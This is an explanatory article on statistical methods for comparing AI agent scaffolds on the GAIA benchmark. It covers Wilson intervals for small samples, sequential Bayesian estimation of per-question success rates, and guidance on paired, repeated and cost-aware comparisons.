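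GAIA has only 26 public Level 3 questions, too few for the simple standard error. In HAL's general scaffold, DeepSeek V3 got none of them right. With p = 0, the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never solve a question of this kind. The Wilson interval, which the Leni paper uses, avoids this. It includes every true success rate that would make the observed score reasonably likely. For zero successes in n attempts, the 95% interval runs from 0 to

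1.96² / (n + 1.96²)

which is about 13% for 26 questions. Leni's own Level 3 score, 15 out of 26, has a Wilson interval from 39% to 74%, so it says little about whether Leni is better or worse than most other agents on hard questions.

*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* addresses a different uncertainty, how often an agent would solve each question over repeated runs. The method starts with a probability distribution over the agent's success rate on each question and updates it after every run. If all rates are equally likely at the start, the distribution after r successes in n runs is Beta(1 + r, 1 + n − r). One success in one run gives a 19% chance that the agent's true success rate on that question is above 90%, and ten successes in ten runs raise that chance to 69%.

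The researchers tried this with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model with web search, on 27 GAIA questions. A single run solved 17 of them, or 63%. Over repeated runs, its estimated average accuracy was 54%. The most likely number of questions it could solve more than 90% of the time was only six, which is the more relevant result for an assistant that has to work every time.

The method also saves money by choosing which question to run next. Researchers learn little from rerunning a question that the agent has solved ten times out of ten, so the method spends the extra runs on questions whose outcome is still uncertain. On the two agent benchmarks in the study, it needed 43% to 44% fewer runs than repeating every question equally often. To compare two agents, the researchers pick questions that would reduce the uncertainty about both and run both agents on them. In a simulation with a very small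 budget, this approach identified the better agent 84% of the time, compared with 73% for equal repetition.

These estimates treat the 27 questions as fixed, so they describe how the agent would do on the same questions again. Miller's standard errors also account for the other questions GAIA could have included. A claim that one architecture is better in general needs standard errors like Miller's, no matter how many times researchers repeat each question.

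### How to design a fair comparison

To test whether one scaffold is better than another on questions like GAIA's, researchers could start by running four models from at least two developers in both scaffolds. They could then measure the scaffold's effect on each model separately and see whether it differs between models, as it did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

Both scaffolds should have the same search engine, file readers and image tools, unless the researchers want to compare the tools themselves. They should also have the same spending limit per question and the same number of attempts. If one scaffold normally spends less, the researchers can let it search longer or choose its final answer by a vote among several candidates.

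Each combination needs several runs, and the runs of the two scaffolds should alternate. HAL's team found that one company replaced a DeepSeek model with a newer version without changing the name developers use to request it. If one scaffold had been run only before that change and the other only after it, a difference in their scores could have come from either the scaffold or the model.

At HAL's recorded prices, running GPT-4.1, o4-mini (low), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (high) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 once in each scaffold on GAIA costs about $1,200. Running each combination five times would cost about $6,000, which a laboratory could manage but a hobbyist might not.

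Before calculating scores, the researchers should read the logs for leaked answers and technical failures. They should repeat failed runs under a rule set in advance and applied to both scaffolds. Repeating only the failures of a favoured design would give it extra attempts.

The analysis should be paired. For o4-mini (low), the general scaffold solved 96 questions and Open Deep Research solved 79. The 17-question lead could arise in different ways:

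| | Only the general scaffold right | Only Open Deep Research right | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the scaffolds were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| If they disagree on 45 questions | 31 | 14 | About 2% |
| If they disagree on 85 questions | 51 | 34 | About 8% |

The first result would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level and the second would not, even though the total scores are identical. Readers cannot tell the two apart from published totals, so researchers should release the result for every question.

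Repeated runs also help, within limits. If two scaffolds disagree on 30% of GAIA's public questions in single runs, their scores must differ by at least about 8.4 points for the gap to be significant. If half of that disagreement is random variation between runs, averaging five runs lowers the threshold to about 6.5 points. More runs cannot lower it much below 6.

The last step is to repeat the experiment on a second benchmark that neither team used to develop its scaffold. If the same scaffold wins with most of the models on both benchmarks, the researchers have good reason to prefer its architecture for this kind of work. If the winner changes from model to model, a developer should choose the model and the scaffold together.
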